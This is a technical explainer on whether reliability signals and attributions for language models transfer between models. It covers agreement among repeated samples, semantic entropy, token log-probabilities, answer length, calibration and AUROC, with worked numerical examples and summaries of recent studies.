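# Which Reliability Signals and Attributions Carry Over Between Language Models

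## What does it mean for a reliability estimate or an attribution to transfer?

A reliability estimate is a number that predicts whether a particular answer from a language model is correct. An attribution is a set of scores that divides responsibility for an answer among its possible causes: pieces of the prompt, parts of the model, or training examples. Researchers and engineers work out both on particular models, which providers keep replacing. Something measured or fitted on one model, the source model, transfers if it still holds for another, the target model.

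Suppose a team uses a language model to answer questions about insurance policies. The team asks the model each question five times and records the share of replies that agree, the length of the answer, and the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. A formula fitted on old answers that staff had marked right or wrong combines these measurements into a score between 0 and 1, and a person checks any answer that scores below 0.5. The team then switches to a newer model. The code still produces scores between 0 and 1, but nobody has yet checked whether a low score still indicates a wrong answer, or whether 0.5 is still a sensible threshold.

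### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to every vector. In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens in the text, and a small feed-forward network works on each token's vector separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. It is a running sum of everything the earlier layers contributed, which researchers call the residual stream.

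After the last layer the model rescales the vector and uses it to score every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. Write z for the rescaled vector and u(t) for a fixed vector that belongs to token t. The score, or logit, is the dot product z · u(t). A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. The logarithm of a token's probability is its log-probability, and it works out as

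log P(t) = z · u(t) − C,

where C is the logarithm of that total and is the same for every token. Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, "Yes", "No" and "Maybe", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the log-probabilities to −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41.

The log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No" is 1, exactly the difference between the two logits, because C cancels. This difference is called the log-odds. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study of when open models can explain closed ones, bases its method on this cancellation. It lets anyone who can see the two log-probabilities compute a quantity that is exactly linear in the model's last hidden state, without seeing that state.

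To write an answer, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again. This choice is usually random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer, and it depends on this randomness.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's hidden states to predict some property, such as whether the model's answer is correct. The simplest probe multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum to a probability.

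### Three levels of access

What a team can measure depends on how much of the model it can see.

| Access to the model | Reliability signals within reach | Attributions within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Agreement between samples, length, stated confidence (a confidence level that the model writes when asked) | Remove part of the prompt and see whether the answers change |
| Text with token log-probabilities | All of the above, and the probabilities of the tokens in the answer | Remove part of the prompt and measure the change in log-odds |
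| Full internals | All of the above, and probes on hidden states | Attribution to layers and other components; attribution to training examples, if the training data is also at hand |

Signals from the first two rows are output-based, meaning they need only what the model emits. This division fits the literature fairly well. The survey *Rethinking the Uncertainty* (Beigi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts estimation methods into four groups. Consistency-based and self-evaluation methods can mostly run on text, logit-based methods need token probabilities, and internal-based methods need hidden states.

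Users can get all three levels from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Commercial providers offer the first and, less and less often, the second. Chlenski and colleagues left the Claude and GPT-5 families out of their comparison because, they write, neither exposes any log-probabilities to users. This still appears to be true of Claude. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide for developers who call Claude through OpenAI's software library, lists the request fields for log-probabilities as ignored and the response field as always empty. The guide covers only that compatibility layer, so it supports the Meta statement but doesn't quite settle it for Claude's own interface. It also says that the layer ignores most unsupported fields without raising an error, so teams like the one above may not notice that a signal is missing.

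The statement is too broad for the GPT-5 family. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, that model returns log-probabilities only when the developer sets its reasoning effort to "none", so that it answers without generating reasoning first. Requesting them at any other setting, or from the older GPT-5, GPT-5 mini or GPT-5 nano, produces an error. Even at the permitted setting, users who tested several models often hit server errors when they asked for two or more alternative tokens, though they mostly got the log-probability of the token the model had chosen, according to *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The chosen token's log-probability is enough for a score that averages over the answer, but log-odds need the values for both "Yes" and "No".

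OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* keeps the same rule. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the "none" setting, so they can return log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model in that guide, lack the setting, so they cannot. Even with a model that has the setting, a team that measures log-probabilities with reasoning off but runs the model with reasoning on is assuming that the measurements transfer between the two modes.

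Google has moved in the same direction. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for the Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a question on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported getting none from the newer models and was told that this was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return them. In another thread there, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users said the feature had worked on preview versions and then stopped working overnight. One of them had also lost it on Gemini 2.5, but J_Kvt still had it on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it is unclear whether the 2.5 models still support it. Forum posts are weaker evidence than documentation. Still, a team can lose a signal built on token probabilities when it changes model, or when the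 provider stops returning those probabilities for the model it already uses.

### Ranking and calibration

Suppose the signal is available on both models. There are then two separate properties that it may keep or lose.

Ranking is how well a score puts correct answers above wrong ones, whatever its scale. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

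Say the insurance team has four answers. Two are correct, with scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and two are wrong, with scores of 0.8 and 0.4. That makes four pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The 0.9 beats both 0.8 and 0.4. The 0.7 beats 0.4 but loses to 0.8. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75. (Four answers are far too few to judge a score by, but the arithmetic is the same for four thousand.)

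Calibration is the match between a stated probability and the observed share of correct answers. Among answers with a score near 0.8, about 80% ought to be correct. Beigi and colleagues make this match the difference between confidence and reliability: a model can attach a high score to a wrong answer or a low score to a right one, and a confidence score is only safe to act on once someone has aligned it with actual rates of success. The common measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by score, takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

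ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average score in bin|.

If the team's four scores are split into two bins at 0.5, the upper bin holds 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Its average score is 0.8 and its accuracy is two thirds, a gap of about 0.13. The lower bin holds only the wrong answer scored 0.4, so its gap is 0.4. Weighting the gaps by each bin's share of the answers, three quarters and one quarter, gives an ECE of 0.2.

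Dividing every score by ten gives the correct answers 0.09 and 0.07 and the wrong ones 0.08 and 0.04. The same three pairs are in order, so AUROC is still 0.75. AUROC depends only on which of two scores is larger, so no order-preserving change of scale can alter it. But calibration gets worse. All four answers now fall in the lower bin with an average score of 0.07, while half of them are correct, so ECE rises to 0.43. The team's cut-off of 0.5, which used to flag one answer, now flags all four.

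A score can also be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Assigning 0.5 to every answer in this set would give an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

If the ordering carries over to a new model but the scale does not, the team can fit a new conversion from score to probability using a sample of marked answers from that model. Rescaling that preserves order cannot restore an ordering that was lost in the change of model.

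### What exactly carries over

"The score transfers" can therefore mean several things, and people who disagree about it are sometimes talking about different ones.

Transfer may mean that the procedure carries over, so the team can ask the new model each question five times and tally the answers, as it did with the old one. This is the weakest claim, but it can still fail. A procedure that reads token probabilities cannot run on GPT-6 Astra. Sampling can, but OpenAI tells developers to omit the temperature setting, which controls how much randomness enters the choice of tokens, whenever reasoning is on. Differences between the two models' samples may therefore reflect the sampling settings as well as the models.

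A stronger claim is that the procedure still ranks correct answers above wrong ones when the team recomputes everything on the target model. AUROC on the target's own answers measures this, but a person must first mark some of those answers as correct or wrong.

If the team also reuses the formula weights and the 0.5 cut-off it fitted on the old model, it assumes that a given mix of agreement, length and token probability means the same chance of error in both models. Suppose answers with a score of 0.5 were correct half the time in the old model and are correct 80% of the time in the new one. The score might still rank answers just as well, but the old cut-off would send people many more correct answers to check than before. If the new model's hidden states have a different number of entries, a probe's old weights cannot be applied to them at all.

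The last possibility is that the resulting values carry over, so that a given input gets the same number from both models. This is seldom desirable for a reliability estimate, because the score should change if the new model gets right a question that the old one got wrong. Identical values can even be useless. If the new model is correct where the four scores above are 0.7 and 0.4 and wrong where they are 0.9 and 0.8, every value has carried over, but AUROC has dropped from 0.75 to zero.

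### Attribution

For attributions the emphasis is reversed, because the values themselves are the claim. Saying that the third sentence of a prompt drove an answer means reporting a number for that sentence in that model. Applying the explanation to a different model means claiming that the number, or at least its rank among the others, would be much the same there. Chlenski and colleagues test how well the target model's values follow a linear function of the source model's, an intermediate standard that allows for a change of scale but requires more than the same order.

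Input attribution identifies which parts of the prompt affected the output. The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes one piece of the prompt, runs the model again and records the change in the output. If the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" are 2.0 with the full insurance policy in the prompt and 0.5 without the clause on flood damage, that clause has an attribution of 1.5. Because the method needs only log-probabilities, Chlenski and colleagues could apply it to closed models. They found that models often agree on an answer but differ in which parts of the prompt drove it. They caution that removing a piece may leave a prompt unlike those the model normally receives, and some of the measured change may come from that.

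Attribution to components tries to identify which parts of the model produced an output. The last hidden state in the residual stream is a sum of what each layer added, so researchers can split the log-odds into the direct contributions of each attention or feed-forward component, as long as they allow for the final rescaling. To find indirect effects, they intervene on the model, for instance by replacing a component's output with its output on another prompt. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. All of these methods require full access to the model's internals, and Chlenski and colleagues warn that leave-one-out results on the prompt may not be appropriate evidence for claims about circuits.

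Training-data attribution tries to identify the examples from which a model learned an answer. An example's score is how much the output would have changed if the developer had trained the model without it. Retraining a large model once per example is infeasible, so researchers estimate the change, often from gradients, which describe how training on each example would change the model's weights. The estimate requires both the weights and the training set. If two models have different training sets, their scores can be compared only for examples that appear in both.

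## Does agreement among repeated answers signal reliability in every model?

A team can compute agreement among repeated answers for almost any model. But agreement indicates reliability only if the model's answers agree more when they are right than when they are wrong, and this is truer of some models than others.

### From repeated answers to a score

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency as a way to raise accuracy. The user asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, samples several replies to the same question, and takes the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning. With 40 samples per question, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of grade-school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Engineers have since used agreement, the share of samples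 that give the most common answer, to estimate reliability.

Counting is easy when answers are numbers or option letters. In free text, two replies can mean the same thing in different words. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping replies by meaning before counting them. A language model trained to judge entailment compares the replies in pairs and treats two as equivalent if each one follows from the other. If p(i) is the share of replies in group i, the entropy over the groups is

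H = −Σ p(i) ln p(i).

Suppose the insurance team asks whether a policy covers a flooded basement and gets five replies: "Yes", "It's covered", "The policy pays for this", "No" and "Only with the flood add-on". The first three form one group and the others stand alone, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and the entropy is about 0.95. Five replies with the same meaning would give 0, and five with different meanings would give ln 5, or about 1.61. Low entropy signals a reliable answer. Entropy also depends on how the minority splits. If the two dissenting replies had agreed with each other, agreement would still be 0.6 but entropy would be 0.67.

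Self-consistency and semantic entropy both rely on wrong answers varying. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, reach the same final answer more often than incorrect ones do. If a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, the majority vote selects it and the entropy is low.

Agreement scores also describe only the answers that the model itself produces. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) sampled replies from three open models but used agreement among the replies to judge answers supplied by a benchmark. AUROC was between 0.43 and 0.54, about chance. Aiersilan attributes this to the test design, since the replies had no connection with the answer being judged.

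### Errors that repeat in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers that a model repeats when sampled again. They drew 15 more samples for every wrong answer and called the answer a self-consistent error if all 15 meant the same as the original. They then tested semantic entropy twice on each model, once with only self-consistent errors as the wrong answers and once with only errors that varied between samples.

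For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, AUROC was 0.46 on self-consistent errors and 0.88 on other errors. Across four models and two datasets, AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors and from 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors.

The low figures follow almost directly from the definition. A self-consistent error, one that repeats in every sample, has an entropy at or near zero, so a correct answer can match that entropy but can hardly have a lower one. Tan and colleagues counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. As models get larger, agreement therefore misses a growing share of their errors.

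Models sometimes repeat an answer to a multiple-choice question for reasons that have little to do with its content. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) shuffled the options of 48 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark with four options per question. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content under every ordering for only 35% of the questions, compared with 56% for the larger GPT-4.1. Five replies of "C" may partly reflect a preference for the third position, and the strength of that preference depends on the model.

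### What happens when a model reasons first

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. They usually also differ from other models in size and training, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of reasoning. In the single-author preprint *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) avoids this problem by using Qwen3, an open-weight model family in which users can switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights.

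Althoubi ran Qwen3 at two sizes, 8 and 32 billion parameters, in both modes, along with two Olmo-3 models that reason and two Gemma-3 models that do not. Counting each mode of each Qwen3 size separately gives eight models. Each model answered each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples.

To measure how far errors pile up, Althoubi used a collision index, the probability that two wrong samples drawn at random for the same problem give the same wrong answer. If a problem has n wrong samples, of which n(a) give the answer a, the index is

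C = Σ n(a) × (n(a) − 1) ÷ (n × (n − 1)).

If five wrong answers are A, A, A, B and C, there are 5 × 4 = 20 ways to draw one and then another. Both are A in 3 × 2 = 6 of these draws, and B and C cannot match because each appears only once. The index is therefore 6/20 = 0.3. It would be 1 if all five answers were the same and 0 if all five were different. The calculation excludes correct samples.

Switching reasoning on raised the average index in all ten comparisons, one for each model size on each benchmark. The increases ranged from 0.035 to 0.431, with a median of 0.133. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the index rose from 0.297 to 0.487 on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. It rose from 0.609 to 0.744 on GPQA Diamond, even though both modes chose from the same four options. Four of the ten increases had confidence intervals that included zero, so the main evidence is that the index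 rose in every comparison.

Reasoning made the models more accurate, so the remaining errors came from a smaller and harder set of problems, which might explain the increase. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes produced at least two errors. The index rose in all nine usable comparisons, and a tenth had too few problems to use.

Concentrated errors should make voting less helpful, but only on problems where fewer than half the samples are correct. When most samples are correct, the correct answer wins the vote however the errors are distributed. Problems with fewer than half the samples correct made up 36.9% of the total on average with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on. Althoubi treats this as the share of problems that voting can decide. That somewhat overstates the share, because it includes problems with no correct sample, where voting can't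 select a correct answer.

The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, taking eight samples instead of one cut the error rate by about a quarter, both in the four models that reasoned and in the four that did not. On the other benchmarks, it cut the error rate by 16% with reasoning and 9% without.

Agreement also continued to rank answers well. Althoubi computed entropy over the eight final answers, using exact matching because they were all numbers or letters. Its AUROC, averaged over the five benchmarks, was between 0.828 and 0.879 for all eight models. In the same study, the relation between log-probability and correctness changed direction between models, and length predicted correctness much less well on new benchmarks. Agreement ranked answers slightly less well when reasoning was on. For the larger Qwen3 model, turning reasoning on lowered the AUROC of agreement from 0.956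 to 0.939 on MATH-500 and from 0.893 to 0.830 on the other four benchmarks together. The smaller model showed the same pattern, although the results for individual benchmarks were mixed.

Collision can rise this much while ranking barely changes because the index compares wrong answers with each other, whereas AUROC compares wrong answers with correct ones. Suppose typical agreement rises from 0.4 to 0.6 for wrong answers and stays at 0.9 for correct ones. The typical wrong answer still ranks below the typical correct one, but a cut-off of 0.5 no longer catches the typical error.

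These results come from eight samples per problem, and only one model family allowed the on/off comparison. The preprint's text gives 92.9% as the lowest share of samples with a usable answer, but a table in the appendix shows a low of 91.0%. This difference is too small to explain the main results.

### Lucky guesses limit AUROC

On GPQA Diamond, agreement had an AUROC of 0.605 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.773 for Qwen3-32B with reasoning on. Part of this gap comes from Gemma's lower accuracy, so the gap alone doesn't show that agreement is a much worse signal for Gemma.

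Suppose a model reliably gets a fraction K of the questions right and picks at random on the rest, with a chance c of success (0.25 with four options). Its accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c, which rearranges to

K = (a − c) ÷ (1 − c).

A perfect signal would rank every reliably correct answer above every wrong one. It could not separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, though, and would put those pairs in the right order only half the time. Reliable answers make up K/a of the correct answers and lucky guesses make up (1 − K)c/a, so the highest possible AUROC is

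K/a + (1 − K)c/(2a).

Althoubi calls this the guessing ceiling. Counting only replies that named one of the options, Gemma's accuracy was 0.386. That gives K = 0.18, so lucky guesses account for about 53% of its correct answers, and the ceiling is 0.735. Qwen's accuracy of 0.695 gives a ceiling of 0.927.

The AUROCs of Gemma and Qwen differ by 0.17, and their ceilings differ by 0.19. Agreement still works better on Qwen than on Gemma, since its AUROC covers 64% of the distance from chance to the ceiling on Qwen and 45% on Gemma. But the raw difference in AUROC mixes the quality of the signal with the accuracy of the model, and the same problem affects any comparison of AUROCs on multiple-choice questions between models of unequal accuracy.

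The formula gives only an approximate limit because it assumes that a model without the answer guesses at random. A model that repeatedly picks a plausible wrong option does worse than chance on those questions, so its true K and true ceiling are both higher than the formula gives.

### Weighted votes

Plain voting counts every sample equally. One refinement is to give more weight to samples that look more confident, and a team with access to token probabilities or hidden states can compute these weights in several ways.

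Althoubi tested seven weighting schemes. Six used one kind of signal each, and the seventh used a formula fitted on all six. Across eight models and five benchmarks, none of the 280 combinations beat plain voting by a statistically significant margin after correction for the number of tests. Before the correction, five reached the usual 5% level, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. With so few differences, the tests had little chance of detecting a small advantage, but they do show that any advantage was too small to matter much in practice.

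Wang and colleagues had found something similar with PaLM-540B. Weighting each reply by its length-adjusted probability gave 74.1% accuracy on the grade-school maths problems, against 74.4% for an unweighted vote. The adjusted probabilities were so close together that the weights hardly mattered.

By contrast, *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) reports that CISC, a method that weights each reply by the model's own assessment of its confidence, matched or beat plain voting with fewer samples. This doesn't directly contradict Althoubi, who compared the methods only at eight samples each and so did not test whether weighting reduces the number needed.

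### Ranking and cut-offs in a new model

Higher agreement does not always mean an answer is more likely to be correct. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples for each GPQA Diamond question from two small models and sorted the questions by agreement. For Qwen2.5-7B, the majority answer was correct on 34% of questions with agreement below 0.5, 28% of those between 0.5 and 0.75, and 52% of those above 0.75. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 30%, 33% and 29%, so high-agreement answers were no more accurate than low-agreement ones.

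Llama's single-sample accuracy was only 27%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Althoubi's formula gives such a model a guessing ceiling of about 0.56, so agreement could barely rank its answers by reliability.

A vote over 64 samples was also less likely to be correct than a single sample on most questions (56.6% for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama). For example, if a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a large vote is almost never right. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because accuracy improved greatly on a minority of questions.

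Bahuguna does not explain why agreement fails to signal reliability. Althoubi suggests that it fails because reasoning concentrates errors. That cannot be the whole explanation, since neither of Bahuguna's models is a reasoning model.

In stronger models, agreement usually gives some information about whether the majority answer is correct. Ding analysed 265,000 samples that 53 graduate students had drawn from three sizes of GPT-4.1, on GPQA Diamond and on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. The rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match in order, was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59.

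On the same GPQA questions, GPT-4.1's repeated answers agreed more than GPT-4.1 mini's (0.89 versus 0.82 on average), but its majority answer was correct less often (48% versus 52%). The students wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Ding later repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known model versions. The larger model again had higher agreement, but the two models were equally accurate.

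A cut-off of 0.8 would therefore have meant something different for each model. The table gives Ding's error rates on GPQA Diamond among answers that reached that cut-off. The Claude figures come from an exploratory check on 48 questions, in which Ding could not control the sampling settings, so small differences in those figures mean little.

| Model | Samples per question | Share wrong when agreement is 0.8 or more |
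|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50 | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 36% |

The prompt also affects the error rate above the cut-off. In a separate comparison, asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step lowered this rate from 39% to 28%.

Even where agreement is too weak to confirm that an answer is correct, it can still save money by reducing the number of samples needed. In a simulation on the stored samples, Ding stopped sampling as soon as a consensus formed. This used 60% fewer samples on average and did not change the majority answer's error rate.

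Agreement is a better sign of reliability when a more accurate model answers easier questions, but the remaining errors are harder to find. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions about finance. They mostly measured consistency across altered versions of a question, such as paraphrases, translations and reordered options, rather than across repeated samples of the same prompt. About 34% of the 2,378 answers with a consistency below 0.8 were wrong, compared with about 6% of the 20,792 answers at or above 0.8. The odds of an error were roughly eight times as high in the low-consistency group.

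Yet the high-consistency group contained 60% of all errors, because it held nearly nine tenths of the answers. A stricter cut-off would have removed few of these errors, since in 78% of them the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. Asking a second model only partly helps, because the two models shared such errors more often than chance would predict.

Zhang and colleagues advise teams to check a small sample of answers before they trust a consistency filter in a new domain. The variation in Ding's table is a reason to do the same for a new model. The insurance team can keep asking each question five times, but it also needs to check some answers where all five replies agreed. If it checks only the disputed ones, it won't learn how often the new model gives the same wrong answer all five times.

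## Do token probabilities, length and stated confidence mean the same in every model?

Token probabilities, length and stated confidence take less compute than agreement, because they need only one answer per question, sometimes with a follow-up request, rather than several. A switch to another model can change whether a high value points to a right or a wrong answer, how well the signal separates the two, and what a particular value means. The meaning of particular values changes most. A signal's ranking of answers usually carries over better, but some signals separate right from wrong answers much less well in one model than in another, and the ranking by answer log-probability may even reverse.

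### Token probabilities

If a model gives an answer a low probability, the answer should be less likely to be right. Most answers have several tokens, so researchers have to decide how to combine the token probabilities. For example, if an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the log-probabilities are −0.11, −0.22 and −0.69, which add up to −1.02. The sum falls as answers get longer, so researchers often use the average (−0.34) or the lowest value (−0.69) instead.

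Althoubi, whose experiment switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3, also fitted a formula for each model that predicts whether an answer is correct from six signals: agreement, length, hedging words, a probe, and the log-probability and entropy of the answer tokens. If a signal has a positive coefficient, answers with a higher value of that signal are more likely to be correct when the other five signals are held equal.

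For Qwen3-8B, the coefficient on answer log-probability was −0.176 with reasoning on and +0.129 with it off, although the network was the same. All four reasoning models had negative coefficients, and three of the four non-reasoning models had positive ones. The exception was Qwen3-32B, whose coefficient stayed negative when reasoning was turned off, going from −0.379 to −0.080.

Althoubi suggests that a chain of reasoning commits the model to an answer before it writes the answer. If the working ends with "so the total is 42", the model will give "42" a probability close to 1 whether or not the working is sound. The log-probability then measures how firmly the reasoning settled on 42. Bahuguna's measurements on two small models fit this account. Samples that disagreed with the majority had a median margin of about 20.5 in log-probability, or odds of roughly 800 million to one, and the margins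 were no larger for samples that agreed with the majority.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They had planned to compare token probabilities with stated confidence, but found that once a model's working names an option, the probabilities of the final answer tokens are heavily biased. They tested GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, none of which is a reasoning model, so ordinary step-by-step working is enough to cause the problem. This complicates the explanation for the change of sign, because even with reasoning off, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 1,200 tokens per problem on MATH-500, far more than a bare answer needs. For the explanation to hold, long reasoning would have to commit the model to an answer more firmly than shorter working does, which Althoubi did not test.

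The evidence for the reversal is also thin. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B got only about 4% of its 4,000 MATH-500 answers wrong, which left few errors for the fit, and Althoubi gives no confidence intervals for the coefficients. The negative coefficient means only that among answers with the same agreement, length and other signals in the fit, those with a higher log-probability were less often correct. Log-probability on its own may still rank right answers above wrong ones. Still, a team should not assume that the coefficient has the same sign in a new model or mode. It cannot check the sign for OpenAI's models with reasoning on, because they then return no log-probabilities.

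Entropy over the answer tokens is even less dependable. It measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the candidates for a token, and low entropy should indicate a correct answer. On MATH-500 it did, but only weakly, in both sizes and both modes of Qwen3, where AUROC ran from 0.586 to 0.618. In the Gemma-3 and Olmo-3 models AUROC ran from 0.389 to 0.478, so low entropy tended to accompany wrong answers. When Althoubi averaged over all five benchmarks, the two Olmo models rose to about 0.6, and only Gemma stayed below chance. For Olmo-3-Think-32B, AUROC ranged from 0.389 on MATH-500 to 0.803 on AIME.

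Entropy over sampled answers, the measure from the previous section, was much steadier, with an AUROC of at least 0.599 for all eight models on every benchmark. Teams that see "entropy" in a paper or software library should therefore check which of the two quantities it refers to.

Token probabilities may be more useful when tracked across the whole chain of reasoning. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) tracks the entropy of Qwen 2.5's next-token probabilities as it solves grade-school maths problems. Entropy falls during both correct and incorrect solutions, but average entropy differs clearly between the two in some stretches, and the entropy profile across the whole solution predicts whether the final answer is right.

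In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) averaged entropy over the full reasoning of three models on four benchmarks. Answers with lower entropy were more likely to be correct in all three models. Among answers of similar length, entropy's AUROC was 0.661 for Gemma 4, 0.689 for Qwen3.5 and 0.626 for Magistral 1.1. The signal's direction and approximate strength carried over, at least between these reasoning models. A simpler score based on peak token probability was at chance for Gemma (0.496) and Qwen (0.503) but reached 0.576 for Magistral.

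The scale of token probabilities varies much more. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested small open models, five of them most closely. On MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject benchmark with ten options per question, the ECE of the answer token's probability ranged from 0.085 for Llama-3.2-3B to 0.497 for Gemma-3-4B.

The scale of token probabilities depends partly on whether they are normalized over the valid answers, a detail that papers often omit. Suppose a model gives the option letters A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, and the other 0.5 goes to words such as "The" that might open a sentence. The raw probability of A is 0.3, but dividing it by the total for the four letters gives 0.6. A model that tends to open with a sentence will have low raw probabilities for every letter, even when its normalized probability for one of them is high.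 Across 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, Karmakar and Chatterjee found that ECE differed by 0.149 on average between the two definitions. For Mistral-7B on a sentiment task, ECE was 0.891 with the raw probability and 0.066 with the normalized one.

### Length

Length is the number of tokens the model writes, including its reasoning. Models tend to write more on problems that are hard for them, so a long answer should be more likely to be wrong.

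In *Trace Length Is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic and colleagues (2026) linked the usefulness of trace length to reasoning training. According to Althoubi, they found AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for base models, and concluded that the training fundamentally changes how length relates to correctness.

Althoubi expected the same thing and recorded that prediction in advance, but it was wrong. The table lists the eight models by average answer length on MATH-500, with the AUROC of length on that benchmark (shorter answers rank higher).

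| Model | Reasoning | Average tokens per problem | AUROC of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | No | 771 | 0.929 |
| Gemma-3-12B | No | 859 | 0.893 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 878 | 0.854 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 1,200 | 0.838 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 4,376 | 0.865 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | Yes | 5,155 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 5,251 | 0.868 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | Yes | 6,105 | 0.897 |

Length worked about equally well as a reliability signal with and without reasoning, and it worked best in Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training. Althoubi argues that answer format explains the disagreement. The AUROC of length ran from 0.757 to 0.965 on the three open-ended maths benchmarks and from 0.521 to 0.798 on the two multiple-choice benchmarks. All of Devic and colleagues' figures fall within the multiple-choice range. Their ten benchmarks tested knowledge, mostly in formats where reply length barely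 varies, whereas solutions to competition problems vary greatly in length with the difficulty of the problem.

This shows that length can be a strong signal without reasoning training, but the training may still make a difference on the kind of question that Devic and colleagues used. The effect of format is also hard to separate from that of subject, because all the open-ended problems were mathematics and most of the multiple-choice ones were not. Lucky guesses also lower the AUROC on GPQA Diamond, though they matter little on MMLU-Pro, where the guessing ceiling was at least 0.98 for every model.

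The table also shows why a length cut-off chosen for one model cannot be reused for another. Length ranks MATH-500 answers well in all eight models, but Olmo-3-Think-7B writes about eight times as much as Gemma-3-27B on the same problems, and about 18 times as much on GPQA Diamond. If a team has a person check maths answers longer than 5,000 tokens, that person will see many of Olmo's answers and few of Gemma's, although Gemma makes more mistakes.

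Whether longer answers tend to be better or worse also depends on the task. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports typical lengths of about 3,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B and 15,000 to 29,000 for reasoning models. Most of the models scored slightly higher when they wrote more. The score, F1, is high when a model finds most of the causal links in a text and proposes few false ones. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.50 on the quarter of its answers with the shortest reasoning and 0.58 on the quarter with the longest. The correlation between length and score was weak, never above 0.2, and statistically significant in only two models. Perhaps a thorough answer to this kind of task takes more writing. A rule that treats long answers as suspect would not have helped here.

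Althoubi also tested what happens when the benchmark changes but the model doesn't, by comparing each model's AUROC on MATH-500 with its AUROC on the other four benchmarks together. The AUROC of length fell in all eight models, by 0.079 to 0.220. Agreement got worse in seven models, while log-probability improved in six. About three quarters of the problems in the four new benchmarks are multiple-choice, so the drop for length partly reflects the difference between formats. The drop is still a reason to retest length when the questions change, even if the model stays the same.

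### Signals that partly measure length

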